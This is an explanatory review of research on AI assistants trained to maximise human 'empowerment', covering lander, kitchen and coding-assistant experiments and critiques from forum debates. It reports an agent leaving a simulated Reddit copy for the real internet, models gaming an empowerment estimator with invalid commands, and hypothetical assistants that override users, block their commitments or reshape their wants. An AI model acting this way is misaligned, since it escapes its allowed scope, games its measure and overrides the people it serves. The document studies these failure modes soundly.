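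Twenty people then flew 50 attempts with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The copilot with the bonus had learned to slow and steady the lander, although nobody had programmed it to. Players said it gave them less control over sideways movement, but most found they could work with it.

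The bonus almost doubled the success rate, but it is less clear whether players felt freer or more in control. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control of the lander at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for having asked seven questions. The only clear difference in players' answers was that they thought the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier.

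The size of the bonus mattered a lot. Du and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots and got the best results at 0.001. Larger coefficients made the copilot favor stability more, and when the coefficient was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered without ever landing. A lander in the air can still end up in more places than one on the ground, which could explain the hovering, but the fault may lie in the variance estimate rather than in empowerment itself.

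The researchers found the best coefficient by counting successful landings, which they could do because they knew what the pilots were trying to achieve. A designer who didn't know users' goals couldn't tune the bonus this way. The designer might have to ask users whether the assistant was helping, and would then depend on the kind of feedback that empowerment is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Doors, tunnels and a game of tag

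The planning horizon can matter as much as the size of the bonus. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer and colleagues trained assistants to give another agent, the "leader", more choice, which they measured mainly by how many states the leader could reach. The leader was a program that had already learned to pursue a goal, and the assistant didn't know the goal.

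In one task, a door blocked the leader from its goal, and only the assistant could open it, by standing on a switch. An assistant that looked far enough ahead learned to do this.

In another task, the leader's goal was at the end of a narrow tunnel. An assistant with a long horizon kept out of the way. But an assistant that counted only the states reachable within a few steps, and gave a lot of weight to later rewards, stood at the entrance and kept the leader out. In three steps, an agent at the end of a tunnel one square wide can reach only 4 squares, including its own, while an agent in open space can reach 25. By this measure, the assistant was protecting the leader's choices, even though it was keeping the leader from its goal.

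The tunnel task shows that patience doesn't make up for a short-sighted measure. A patient assistant whose measure has a short horizon will give up something now to keep the leader out of tunnels later. A longer horizon solved the problem here because the assistant could then take account of places beyond a narrow passage, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to settle permanently in a place with few exits.

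Franzmeyer and colleagues also used two larger games. In a foraging game, two agents could collect an apple only by standing next to it at the same time. In a game of tag, assistants learned to shield the leader from its pursuers without any reward for keeping it safe. Counting reachable states takes too much computation in games like these, so the researchers instead measured how varied the leader's next move was likely to be. They report that their assistants performed about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better.

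### Larger grids and a simulated kitchen

Methods for estimating empowerment that worked on small grids didn't work on larger problems. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* addressed this with successor representations, which are learned summaries of the states that tend to follow from the present one. The method records what happens as the assistant and a simulated person act together, then uses that record to improve its contrastive estimate of empowerment, which is the assistant's reward.

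The theorem √E ≤ (β/e) × J, where E is effective empowerment and J is the person's average reward, gives a reason to expect this to help. The proof has two main steps:

1. If every state is always reachable, the direct effects of an action fade in the long run. A person's action now is then informative about the distant future only because it reveals which goal they are pursuing. The information that actions carry about the future therefore can't exceed the information they carry about the goal.
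2. Someone who chooses better actions more often, but not always, reveals their goal only if some actions serve it better than others. If every action brought the same reward, they would choose at random and an observer would learn nothing. Actions that carry a lot of information about the goal are therefore a sign that the person can get a good reward by choosing well.

The theorem sets a minimum for the person's reward, J, but doesn't guarantee that J rises with effective empowerment, E. With β equal to 1, and rewards scaled so that J lies between 0 and 1, an E of 0.02 guarantees a J of at least 0.38, and an E of 0.05 guarantees at least 0.61. An assistant could raise E from 0.02 to 0.05 while J fell from 0.80 to 0.65, and the theorem would still hold, so experiments are needed to find out whether the assistant helps in practice.

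The first experiment used Du and colleagues' grid. With two blocks, the new method and AvE earned similar rewards, although the new method took longer to learn. With more blocks, up to ten, the new method did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The second experiment used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players stood in for the person, while the assistant moved ingredients and dishes. The table gives average rewards in three kitchens. "Reward inference" is a method in which the assistant tries to learn the person's goals.

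| Kitchen | New method | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen, improving rewards over the random assistant by 21%, 40% and 32%. Its lead over AvE exaggerates its success, because AvE never beat the random assistant. That is not surprising, since AvE's estimate relies on random actions, which hardly ever produce a finished meal.

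In one kitchen, where one pot was empty and another was nearly full, the assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion in the empty pot and then add another onion to it. The researchers explain that by following the cook's lead, the assistant was increasing the effect of the cook's actions. An empowering assistant should behave this way if the cook chose the empty pot for a reason, but if the cook hadn't noticed the nearly full pot, it would have been more useful to finish that one first.

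The researchers also trained a grid assistant that considered only its immediate reward, and it did far worse than one with a discount factor of 0.9. Clearing a path often takes several moves, and only the last one brings any benefit.

No real people took part in these tests. The assistant also had to learn by trial and error alongside the person it was helping. This causes few problems in a simulated kitchen, but a real cook might not tolerate it for long.

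### Stopping where the programmer has to decide

Coding assistants suggest text as a programmer types, and the programmer can press a key to accept a suggestion. Long suggestions often start well and then solve the wrong problem, so the programmer has to find and fix the mistake. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* introduces Empower, a method meant to train an assistant to write the obvious part and then stop.

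The method needs a collection of finished programs and a language model that can estimate how likely a piece of text is. It picks a random point in a program and looks at what the programmer wrote next. It then selects the longest stretch that the model finds predictable:

i* = the largest i for which −log₂ p(next i tokens | text so far) < η

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and η (eta) is a threshold the designer sets. The condition requires the whole stretch to have a probability above 2^−η. The researchers then train the assistant to produce this stretch and stop.

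Take a short program that reads some scores and sorts them from highest to lowest:

```
n = int(input())
scores = []
for i in range(n):
    scores.append(int(input()))
scores.sort(reverse=True)
```

Suppose the random point falls just after "for i in". The following table uses invented probabilities and groups the tokens into larger pieces.

| Next piece | Probability of this piece | Probability of the whole stretch | −log₂ of that |
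|---|---|---|---|
| `range(n):` | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| `scores.append(` | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| `int(input()))` | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| `scores.sort(` | 0.25 | 0.21 | 2.27 |
| `reverse=True)` | 0.30 | 0.06 | 4.01 |

In their simulations, the researchers set η to 0.32, so a stretch needed a probability of at least 80%. With that threshold, the assistant would learn to finish the loop that reads the scores and then stop. It would leave the next step to the programmer, who might want to sort the scores, average them or find the highest.

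The model that estimated the probabilities wasn't given the problem the program was meant to solve. If its input had included the task, which was to rank the scores, the sorting line would have been much more predictable, and the assistant would have learned to write that line too.

### The simulated programmers

The method could learn from code that people have written, but in this experiment language models wrote all of it. The researchers took 4,138 problems from a programming competition website, had a model attempt each one once, and kept both the right and wrong answers. The same model then played the human programmer in the tests.

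The tests used 554 programming problems. The simulated programmer received the problem, but the assistant received only the code written so far. In each of up to 50 rounds, the assistant made a suggestion, and the programmer accepted or rejected it and then added up to ten tokens. A program had to pass every check to count as correct.

The main comparison was with an assistant trained on the same programs to write the next 20 tokens and always stop there. Other assistants learned to write 10 tokens or a random number between 1 and 30, or had no extra training. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, and its last column gives the best result among these alternatives.

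| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Next 20 tokens | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |

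The researchers report that Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over an assistant with ordinary fine-tuning. Only one of the six rows in their results matches this figure, with success rising from 9.7% to 28.2%. In the other five rows, the gains over the 20-token assistant range from 31% to 151%, and the average of all six is about 107%.

The 20-token assistant was also a weak baseline. With the Llama programmer, it did worse than the same model without the extra training. Empower's relative gains over the best alternative range from 10% to 151%, and the smallest, 21.8% against 19.8%, is within the margin of error. Empower still came first in every comparison, which is good evidence that the method helps these simulated programmers.

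Part of this advantage may come from avoiding harm. The simulated programmers couldn't change earlier code, so accepting one bad suggestion could ruin a program. An assistant that stops early makes fewer such mistakes. The published results don't include the simulated programmers working alone, so we can't tell how much of Empower's lead comes from useful suggestions and how much from fewer bad ones.

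A high acceptance rate doesn't always mean an assistant is useful. With the Llama programmer, untrained assistants limited to 10 tokens had more of their suggestions accepted than Empower did, but led to fewer correct programs. The researchers therefore also calculated a score that gives credit only for correct programs and reduces that credit for each token the programmer has to read or write. A correct program that required reading 400 tokens and writing 200 would score about 0.87 out of 1. Empower also had the highest score in every row of the results table.

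### Eighteen people

The researchers then tested Empower with 18 people. Each worked on one Python problem, simulating either a player walking across a grid with squares of lava or a keyboard with unusual keys. They worked without help for 25 minutes, then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researcher running the session knew which assistant was which.

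One assistant used Empower, and the other was the same Llama model without extra training, limited to 20 tokens at a time. The researchers chose this pair partly based on a small pilot study.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
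| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants saw 38% fewer suggestions from Empower, accepted them at a 31% higher rate, and deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion. On a separate question, 61% thought Empower's suggestions were more relevant, but with 18 people this could easily be chance.

Fewer deletions don't necessarily mean the suggestions were more accurate. Empower's suggestions were 47% shorter, so there was less to delete. If accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and about 16% of the text from the other assistant. They also accepted fewer suggestions from Empower, about 17 per person compared with 21. Empower did clearly reduce the number of unwanted suggestions, from about 312 per person to 191.

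The study shows that people preferred an assistant that interrupted them less and stopped sooner. It doesn't show that they could do more with its help, since the researchers didn't report whether participants solved the problems more often or more quickly. That comparison would have been hard to interpret anyway, because everyone attempted the same problem three times and presumably got better at it.

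The study with people also used a different threshold from the simulations. The researchers set η to 4 because participants in the pilot study had tended to prefer it. At that setting, a stretch needs a probability of only 1 in 16. In the example with the scores, the assistant would learn to go past the end of the loop and begin the sorting line, although there was only a one in four chance that the programmer wanted it. The version of Empower that people liked was therefore less strict about leaving decisions to them than the one in the simulations.

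### From empowerment to a stopping rule

The link between Empower and effective empowerment depends on several assumptions. The first is that it's enough to look at the programmer's next token. Empower learns by imitating stretches of code that the researchers selected before training. Unlike the assistant in the *Overcooked* experiment, it doesn't act now to increase empowerment later.

The next assumption replaces influence with unpredictability. In the notation used for mutual information,

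I(next token; later text) = H(next token) − H(next token | later text) ≤ H(next token)

where H is uncertainty, measured before the programmer types anything. If the next token is easy to predict, H is small, so the programmer can't have much influence by typing it. An assistant that types it for them therefore takes little away.

Empower stops where the next token is hard to predict, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* presents these as the points where the programmer's next action has more influence. But the inequality works in only one direction, so a large H allows for a lot of influence without guaranteeing it. For example, a program would work the same way whether the programmer called a variable "total", "result" or "answer". If the name appears in the later text, the formula counts it as influence, but gives it the same value as an equally unpredictable choice of algorithm.

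The method also estimates H from a single example. If a programmer writes one token 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the true uncertainty is 0.47 bits. The estimate is 0.15 bits if the example contains the common token and 3.32 bits if it contains the rare one. These errors should partly cancel out over thousands of examples, and the researchers accept that the estimate is rough.

Empower uses a language model's uncertainty in place of the programmer's. A programmer who has read the problem may know exactly what to write next, while a model that hasn't been shown it assigns substantial probability to several continuations. Empower then stops because the model can't predict what the programmer wants, even though the programmer has already decided. Stopping there is useful, but it depends on the limits of the assistant's information rather than on how many options the programmer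 has.

The same threshold rule follows from a much simpler argument that doesn't rely on the idea of empowerment. If programmers accept suggestions that match what they were about to write, an assistant should offer the longest suggestion that is still likely to match.

The simulations suggest that where the assistant stops matters, not just how long its suggestions are. When the Llama-3.1-8B assistant worked with the Llama programmer, the pair solved 28.2% of problems if the assistant was trained with Empower, and 11.2% if it was trained on stretches of random length. The study with people did not make this comparison, so participants might have liked any assistant that made fewer and shorter suggestions.

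These results support a rule about when to stop more than they support the theory of empowerment. To test the theory, researchers would need choices that are easy to predict but have large effects, or the reverse. Most programmers might round a price to the nearest penny without thinking, so Empower would learn to write that line for them, although a shop could lose money if it needed to round up. An assistant that maximised the programmer's influence would stop before that line, but would carry on past variable names, which are hard to predict and matter little. If programmers did better with that assistant, it would be evidence for the theory. All the experiments also used competition problems, and the researchers caution that everyday code often looks quite different.

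### Does measured empowerment go with success?

If the theory is right, agents with more effective empowerment should do better on average across many goals. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, using language models that play text games, browse websites and use software tools. They measured how much influence each model had over its own surroundings, not how much it gave to a user, and they didn't train any model to increase that influence.

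Their estimator uses the same kind of contrastive method as the *Overcooked* experiment. It first converts each description into a list of numbers, so that "the agent is at x=2, y=1" and another wording of the same fact get similar lists. The researchers could calculate the true values in a grid and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between rods. The estimates ranked situations in nearly the same order as the true values (correlations of 0.80 to 0.94). When the researchers reworded the grid descriptions, the typical error was about 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for a method that treated every wording as a new state.

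Models that did better at these games generally had more effective empowerment. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Rewards fell too.

The results were less consistent on realistic tasks. The researchers tested four models on copies of real websites, with tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. On three of the four sites, effective empowerment and reward were strongly correlated (0.83 to 0.94). The fourth, an online shop, showed no clear relationship. The researchers suggest that the models could already move around the shop easily and were limited by their reasoning about prices. With all the sites combined, the correlation was only 0.39, though this was still higher than for simpler measures of variety in a model's behaviour.

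Even a strong correlation across models wouldn't show that empowerment causes success. A more capable model is likely to have more influence over a website and to complete more tasks. To support the use of empowerment in assistants, researchers would have to increase a person's empowerment and check whether they then achieve more of what they want.

Effective empowerment did identify one kind of important moment, when a model gained access to new controls. Song and colleagues changed a website so that models had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could use the administrator's controls. Entering valid details scored 0.27 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored −0.09. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure also shows how imprecise the estimates are. The researchers propose using such scores to detect when an AI gains more access than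 it should, without listing every way it might do so.

Two of the failures show a risk in training an assistant on these estimates. In a test on a copy of the discussion site Reddit, one model left the copy and browsed the real internet in 40% of its attempts, which gave it a high score even though it did badly on its tasks. In a customer-service test for a shop, all the models failed more than 90% of the time, and the smallest ones scored highest because they kept inventing invalid commands. Each command produced a different error message, and the estimator counted that variety as influence. An assistant that used the same estimate to empower its user could raise the score by giving a confused person more ways to produce errors.

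## When does maximising empowerment work against the person?

Many of the assistants that went wrong in those experiments had poor estimates of empowerment or didn't look far enough ahead. An assistant with neither fault could still harm the person it serves, because people often want things that leave them with fewer options.

### Spending money and making commitments

A couple who spend their savings on a boat can no longer spend them on a new kitchen, but they don't mind because they wanted a boat. An assistant that maximises empowerment counts the loss of everything else the money could have bought, but not their enjoyment of the boat. In the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Charlie Steiner objected that an AI that only wanted him to be powerful would oppose him using his power, because he might spend it.

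Some commitments appeal to people because they close options. Two people who marry usually want leaving to become harder. An empowerment maximiser might still approve of the marriage, since a spouse can bring money, skills and family connections, but it would advise both of them to keep leaving easy, for example by keeping their old flats.

Another reader gave the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who tie themselves to a tree. Both groups deliberately give up nearly all their freedom of movement for a while. Cannell replied that the tourists trade one kind of power for another, because they come back with knowledge and a great story. This is probably true of many tourists. But a retired man who wants to see the deep sea once, and will never tell anyone about it, gains very little power for the money he spends.

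### How far ahead should the assistant look?

Whether a maximiser allows a decision can depend entirely on its planning horizon. Suppose a pilot is hovering over a plain with ten minutes of fuel left. If she stays in the air, she can be above any of eight landing sites a minute from now. If she lands, she can only be inside the craft or beside it by then, but within 50 minutes she can walk to any of 32 places near the site. If the fuel runs out, she crashes, and only one outcome is left.

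Within a one-minute horizon, she can reach eight outcomes by hovering (3 bits) and two by landing (1 bit). This holds every minute, including the last, so the assistant, which maximises her empowerment, keeps her in the air until she crashes.

With a one-hour horizon, never landing gives her 0 bits. Landing now gives her 5 bits, for the 32 places near this site. Waiting and then landing at any of the eight sites gives her 8 × 32 = 256 outcomes, or 8 bits. The assistant therefore keeps her from landing until the fuel is nearly gone, even if she already knows where she wants to go.

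The pilot also has £10,000 in savings, which doubles every ten years. Suppose every £1,000 gives her one more yes-or-no choice, or 1 bit, and that she can't spend more than £2,000 in a day. She wants to spend £1,000 on a holiday that will leave her with nothing but memories. An assistant with a one-hour horizon has no reason to stop her, because she will still have more than she could spend in an hour. Over a thirty-year horizon, the £1,000 would grow to £8,000, so the holiday leaves her with 8 fewer bits. If she waits a year, the horizon moves a year further away, and the holiday still leaves her with 8 fewer bits.

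| Horizon | Landing | £1,000 holiday |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | Always prevents it | No reason to prevent it |
| One hour | Allows it just before the fuel runs out | No reason to prevent it |
| Thirty years | Allows it before the fuel runs out | Always prevents it |

Looking one hour ahead works for both decisions here, but an assistant that looked no further would also have no reason to stop her from spending next month's rent.

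*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* tests AvE, the method of Du and colleagues, with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. The assistant opened the door in one task only with a horizon of 3 and kept out of the way in the tunnel task only with a horizon of 1, so none of the three horizons worked in both tasks. The researchers suspect the empowerment estimate was at fault because it partly counted the assistant's own empowerment, so a better estimate might be less sensitive to the horizon.

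The lander copilot that Du and colleagues trained hovered without landing when its empowerment bonus was too large. The reader who mentioned the submarine took this as evidence that empowerment isn't safe to maximise. Cannell answered that the researchers only needed to choose the right settings, and that the game was too short to show how maximising empowerment would work out in the long run. If fuel were limited, crashes were fatal and the pilot could live for years after landing, she would have the most empowerment if she landed safely.

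Cannell is right that a longer horizon prevents the crash. The experiment relied on a rough variance estimate and didn't test long-term empowerment. But the reader's wider point is that people want to be able to commit themselves, and a longer horizon protects that ability only when the commitment is short. The protester will be free again tomorrow, so an assistant that plans a year ahead has little reason to untie her. Someone who takes lifelong religious vows will still have fewer options in forty years, so even an assistant that plans that far ahead has a reason to interfere.

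Cannell also suggested setting the AI's discount rate to match the person's, so that the AI would give up some later wealth for options now. He warned that taking this too far would make empowerment a worse match for long-term values. The change also wouldn't help the pilot take her holiday, because the holiday provides no options at any time.

A related danger is that an AI could keep someone poor today to make them powerful later. The objective in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* limits this by heavily penalising periods of very low power. Under one setting it allows, two years with 1 bit of power each score better than a year with none followed by a year with 10 bits. This would prevent the AI from starving someone now to increase their pension, but the objective still gives no credit for enjoyment.

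Cannell concedes that an AI concerned only with empowerment would always put long-term power ahead of short-term pleasure. He plans to have the AI learn short-term wants separately. That would cover a holiday, but not marriage, children or religious vows, which people want for decades and which permanently close some of their options.

### Choosing to have less power

JenniferRM, another reader of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, imagined living for 500 years, climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn. She would then decide she had had enough and want to end her life, probably with a ceremony and some art. Death reduces a person's empowerment to zero, so she asked how an AI maximising her empowerment would react.

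Cannell answered that an AI concerned only with one person's empowerment would never want her to give up. But he thought the AI might already have made her so powerful that its wishes no longer mattered. An AI that empowered humanity as a whole might accept some suicides, because they would hardly reduce total empowerment.

JenniferRM replied that if she had to overpower the AI or negotiate with it, the proposal had already failed. She added that the AI would object to any reduction in her power, not just to her death. Cannell said she wouldn't have to negotiate, because the AI would want to give her more power, including power over itself. But an AI that can predict her decision has a reason not to hand over that power.

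To a reader who pressed the same objection, Cannell gave a bolder answer. He thinks any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide, so it counts in favour of empowerment that it does the same. His standard for full alignment is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He offers four arguments:

- *An accident.* A cosmic ray gives Bob, who is happy, a small brain tumour that makes him suicidal. The earlier Bob would have wanted the AI to prevent this, and the later Bob would probably accept a cure.
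- *Possible lives.* Across all the ways Bob's life could go, both his happy and his suicidal versions would prefer there to be more happy Bobs and fewer suicidal ones.
- *Patience.* As people become better at predicting and steering the future, they give it more weight, which brings their values closer to empowerment.
- *Other people.* Most people want others to stay alive, and even weak preferences add up over a whole population.

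Most people would want the AI to treat Bob's tumour. But JenniferRM described no tumour and no depression, and after 500 years she might understand her life very well. Cannell also says Bob's earlier wish to live outweighs his later wish to die, whenever the change happened. That rule would lock in people's present values, which Cannell wants to avoid. The argument from other people's preferences may justify preventing some suicides, but it has nothing to do with JenniferRM's ability to pursue her own goals.

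Critics therefore think Cannell's answer concedes their point. Empowerment was attractive because it would help people whatever their goals were. Here he defends it by arguing that wanting to die is a mistake. He may often be right, but one reader pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia, and thought it was the moral choice in some cases. To tell those cases from Bob's, an AI would have to understand why someone wants to die.

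People also give up power without wanting to die. Another commenter noted that someone might turn down power because they know it would corrupt them, because they want other people to have it, or because they don't want to be able to destroy the sun by mistake. A founder who hands her company to its employees and retires loses most of her influence. Cannell's arguments about suicide don't apply to her, but an AI maximising her empowerment would have the same reason to stop her.

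JenniferRM's own remedy is a rule that the AI must never act without the person's permission. The AI could suggest a way for the founder to keep control of her company, and she could say no. The rule would work well if the AI had no influence over her answer, but an AI that needs her permission has a reason to turn her into someone who will give it.

### Changing what the person wants

Byrnes compared two things an AI could do on a Monday. It could gather resources and give them to the person on Tuesday to use for the rest of their life. Or it could brainwash the person to be more power-hungry, so that from Tuesday onwards they were better at acquiring resources themselves. He couldn't see how the formula would approve of the gift and reject the brainwashing.

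An AI that maximises a person's empowerment can raise its total by making her power-hungry. Empowerment in a given state is the maximum over every pattern of action, so changing only her wants doesn't change her empowerment in that state. But the AI maximises a total over the future, and her wants affect which states she reaches. A power-hungry person keeps moving towards states with more empowerment.

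Suppose the gift adds 3 bits to her empowerment each year, while the brainwashing adds 1 bit in the first year, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on. Without discounting, each has added 15 bits after five years. After ten, the gift has added 30 bits and the brainwashing 55. The AI could also do both, and she would then be less likely to spend the gift.

Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would do better to generate the wealth itself than to turn the person into a better earner. He is right that her earnings would hardly matter, but the AI could still increase her wealth by changing how she spends, and the better it is at making money, the more it could add this way. Suppose the AI can earn £1 million a year for her, while she could earn an extra £50,000 if she cared more about money. If she gives £900,000 of the million to an opera company every year, persuading her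 to keep it would add 18 times as much to her wealth as the extra earnings would.

Cannell accepts some of this. He expects that an AI could easily use "some clever words" to steer people towards greater empowerment, and that it might eventually alter their minds more directly. He also grants that it may have a reason to make people as patient as it is. He thinks such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest, and that the AI would have to preserve their identity, since otherwise it would be empowering someone else.

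Steiner answered that the AI would change him as much as it could while keeping him the same person. That limit would have to be fairly loose, because people change a great deal over their lives and remain the same people. The opera patron would still be herself if she became a miser. An AI that maximised felt freedom would have a reason to make people want less, whereas one that maximised empowerment would have a reason to make them want more power.

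A designer could remove much of this incentive by keeping the AI from learning what the person wants. The AI in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, and predicts behaviour by averaging over all the goals people might have. It would gain nothing by turning the patron into a miser, because its prediction of her behaviour would stay the same. But it also couldn't predict that she, unlike most people, would give her money to an opera company.

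That AI does have a reason to change how well people pursue their goals. The paper notes that if people are more rational in some states than others, the AI will favour those states. It might therefore encourage someone to sleep before a big decision, which most people would welcome, but it might also discourage them from falling in love.

### Options that people misuse or can't compare

One commenter imagined an AI that forces a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Typing ten letters would give them about 47 bits of empowerment, but they would have no way of finding the sequence they want, as in Cannell's cryptocurrency example.

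People can also harm themselves with options they fully understand. Adding an option never lowers empowerment as long as the person could ignore it, so an AI maximising empowerment would count a stocked wine cellar as a benefit to a recovering alcoholic. It would treat the cellar as harmful only if it predicted that he would drink and end up with less power later.

Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to provide something a person could use to harm themselves only if it believes they most probably won't. This is a hypothesis, which they don't analyse formally. Suppose a motorbike would add 1 bit to someone's empowerment in each of the next ten years, while a serious crash would reduce it by 4 bits a year for fifty years. If the AI simply adds up the bits, it compares a gain of 10 with a possible loss of 200, and provides the motorbike if the chance of a crash is below 10/200, or 5%.

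Weighing power now against power later protects people from many bad decisions, but it ignores how much they care about riding a motorbike. Someone who has dreamed of motorbikes since childhood might accept a 6% risk, while someone who would just as happily take the bus shouldn't accept 4%. An AI that maximises empowerment would refuse the first person a motorbike and give one to the second.

A large number of harmless options can also be a burden, which psychologists call *choice overload*. In some experiments, people who saw more options were less likely to choose anything or were less satisfied with their choice, but in others the number of options made little difference.

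A simple model shows why the results might vary. Suppose each option has a random value between 0 and 1, and examining one takes time and effort worth 0.01. Someone who examines nine options and picks the best gets 0.90 on average, or 0.81 after subtracting the time and effort. With 99 options, the best is worth 0.99 on average, but examining them all takes time and effort worth 0.99, so the person gains nothing even though their empowerment has risen from 3.2 bits to 6.6.

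However, someone who takes the first option worth at least 0.86 gets about 0.86 on average after costs, even with 99 options. So whether a longer menu helps depends on how the person chooses from it. Standard empowerment leaves this out, but Heitzig and Potham's measure includes it and can favour a shorter menu.

### Keeping the ability but losing the skill

If an AI does everything people ask, they can achieve a great deal without learning to do any of it. One reader of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* shared Cannell's hopes for the future but wanted to earn that power. He compared it to a video game, where barely winning under an almost impossible handicap feels far better than winning easily with an invincibility power-up. He thought people must always have something left to strive for.

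Du and colleagues hope that empowerment will prevent assistants from helping in ways that restrict people. In their hallway example, the person still does the walking, but the formula doesn't require this. If the person can say "take me to the third room" and the robot reliably obeys, they can reach every room without walking.

Suppose a woman moves to Portugal, and her AI translates everything people say to her. Her conversations give her 5 bits of empowerment while the AI is working. If it stops, she has 1 bit if she never learned Portuguese and 4 if she did. Learning takes time she could have used for other things, so it costs her 0.1 bits while the AI is working. If the AI is unavailable for a fraction *q* of the time, her average is

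- 5 − 4q bits if she doesn't learn
- 4.9 − 0.9q bits if she does

An AI that maximises her empowerment would therefore encourage her to learn only if it expected to be unavailable more than about 3% of the time. A more reliable AI has less reason to teach her.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers reduce this dependence by making the AI assume a small chance that it will start to act at random, or even start to reduce people's power. The AI would then have a reason to make sure that people could manage without it. But this values skill only as protection against the AI's failure. If the woman wants to learn Portuguese because she loves the language, an AI that never fails still has no reason to help her learn it.

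### What could a better formula fix?

Some of these problems would disappear if the AI could predict exactly what a person can do and will do, and looked far enough ahead. Such an AI would let the pilot land before she crashed, give no credit for controls that nobody understands, shorten menus for people who feel they have to examine every option, and foresee the motorbike accident. If it also allowed for its own failure, it would teach some useful skills. These are hard engineering problems, but solving them doesn't require knowing what the person values.

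The incentive to change people's wants is also partly a fault of the formula, because an AI that averages over all possible goals gains nothing by turning a patron into a miser. But averaging makes its predictions less accurate, and it is less able to foresee how a particular person will misuse an option.

Better predictions wouldn't help the couple who want a boat, the founder who wants to retire or the woman who loves Portuguese. An AI that knew exactly what they would do could become better at stopping them. Each of them wants something for its own sake that brings less power than the alternative, and even an accurate measure of power counts that choice as an error. The same is true of the pilot if she wants to land early at the third site. The assistant can let her, but it is then acting on what she wants, not on how many places she could reach.

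## Can a measure built on attainable goals do better?

Empowerment is calculated as if people know what every action will do and never pick the wrong one. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose measuring power by how many goals a person could attain in practice, allowing for mistakes. They published the proposal in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* in August 2025 and a revised version a year later.

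Heitzig and Potham's AI holds no beliefs about what a person actually wants, and only predicts how the person would behave under each of many possible goals. If the goal were to catch a train, it might predict that the person would walk to the station but take a wrong turn one time in ten. Their working hypothesis is that such an AI could be useful as well as safe.

### From goals to bits

Each goal is a set of states. A person's capability *C* for a goal, starting from state *s*, is

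- C(s) = 1 if they have already attained it
- C(s) = γ × the average of C(s′) if they haven't

where s′ is the next state and γ is the person's discount factor. *C* is 0 if everything ends before they get there. The result is the chance of attaining the goal, reduced a little for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a goal that is certain but three steps away has a *C* of about 0.97.

The average depends on what the person would do to reach the goal and how the AI and other people would act. If the AI would always stop someone from reaching a goal, *C* for that goal is zero, so the AI gets no credit for an option it would block.

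Goal-attainment power *I* combines the capabilities for all the goals the person might have:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If we ignore delay, one certain goal gives log₂ 1, or 0 bits, and two certain goals give 1 bit. Four goals, each attainable half the time, also give 0 bits, because squaring ½ makes each count as a quarter.

The lift buttons that fail 10% of the time now score log₂ (0.81 + 0.81), or about 0.70 bits, compared with 0.53 bits of empowerment. A panel that calls a lift at random scores −1 bit. The 10% failure rate removes about 15% of the person's control, on a scale from random wiring to perfect wiring, but almost half of their empowerment.

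The new measure also handles several other cases better. The person who takes the kitchen door every morning has no effective empowerment, but has 2 bits of goal-attainment power if they would use the other three doors when they had reason to. A visitor who believes the labels on swapped lift buttons gets the wrong lift every time, so *C* is zero for both lifts. A fortune in cryptocurrency behind an unknown password adds almost nothing to the measure, because nobody who wanted the money would guess the password.

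### How much do the axioms settle?

Heitzig and Potham derive parts of these formulas from axioms, much as Pattanaik and Xu derived the rule of counting options. Their axioms require, for example, that *C* depend only on how likely each course of events is, and that it be zero only when the goal is unattainable. Many formulas satisfy these conditions, so Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest one and call the choice pragmatic.

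The axioms for *I* settle more:

- Power depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are, and unattainable goals add nothing. Together with two technical conditions, this makes power depend on a sum with one term per goal.
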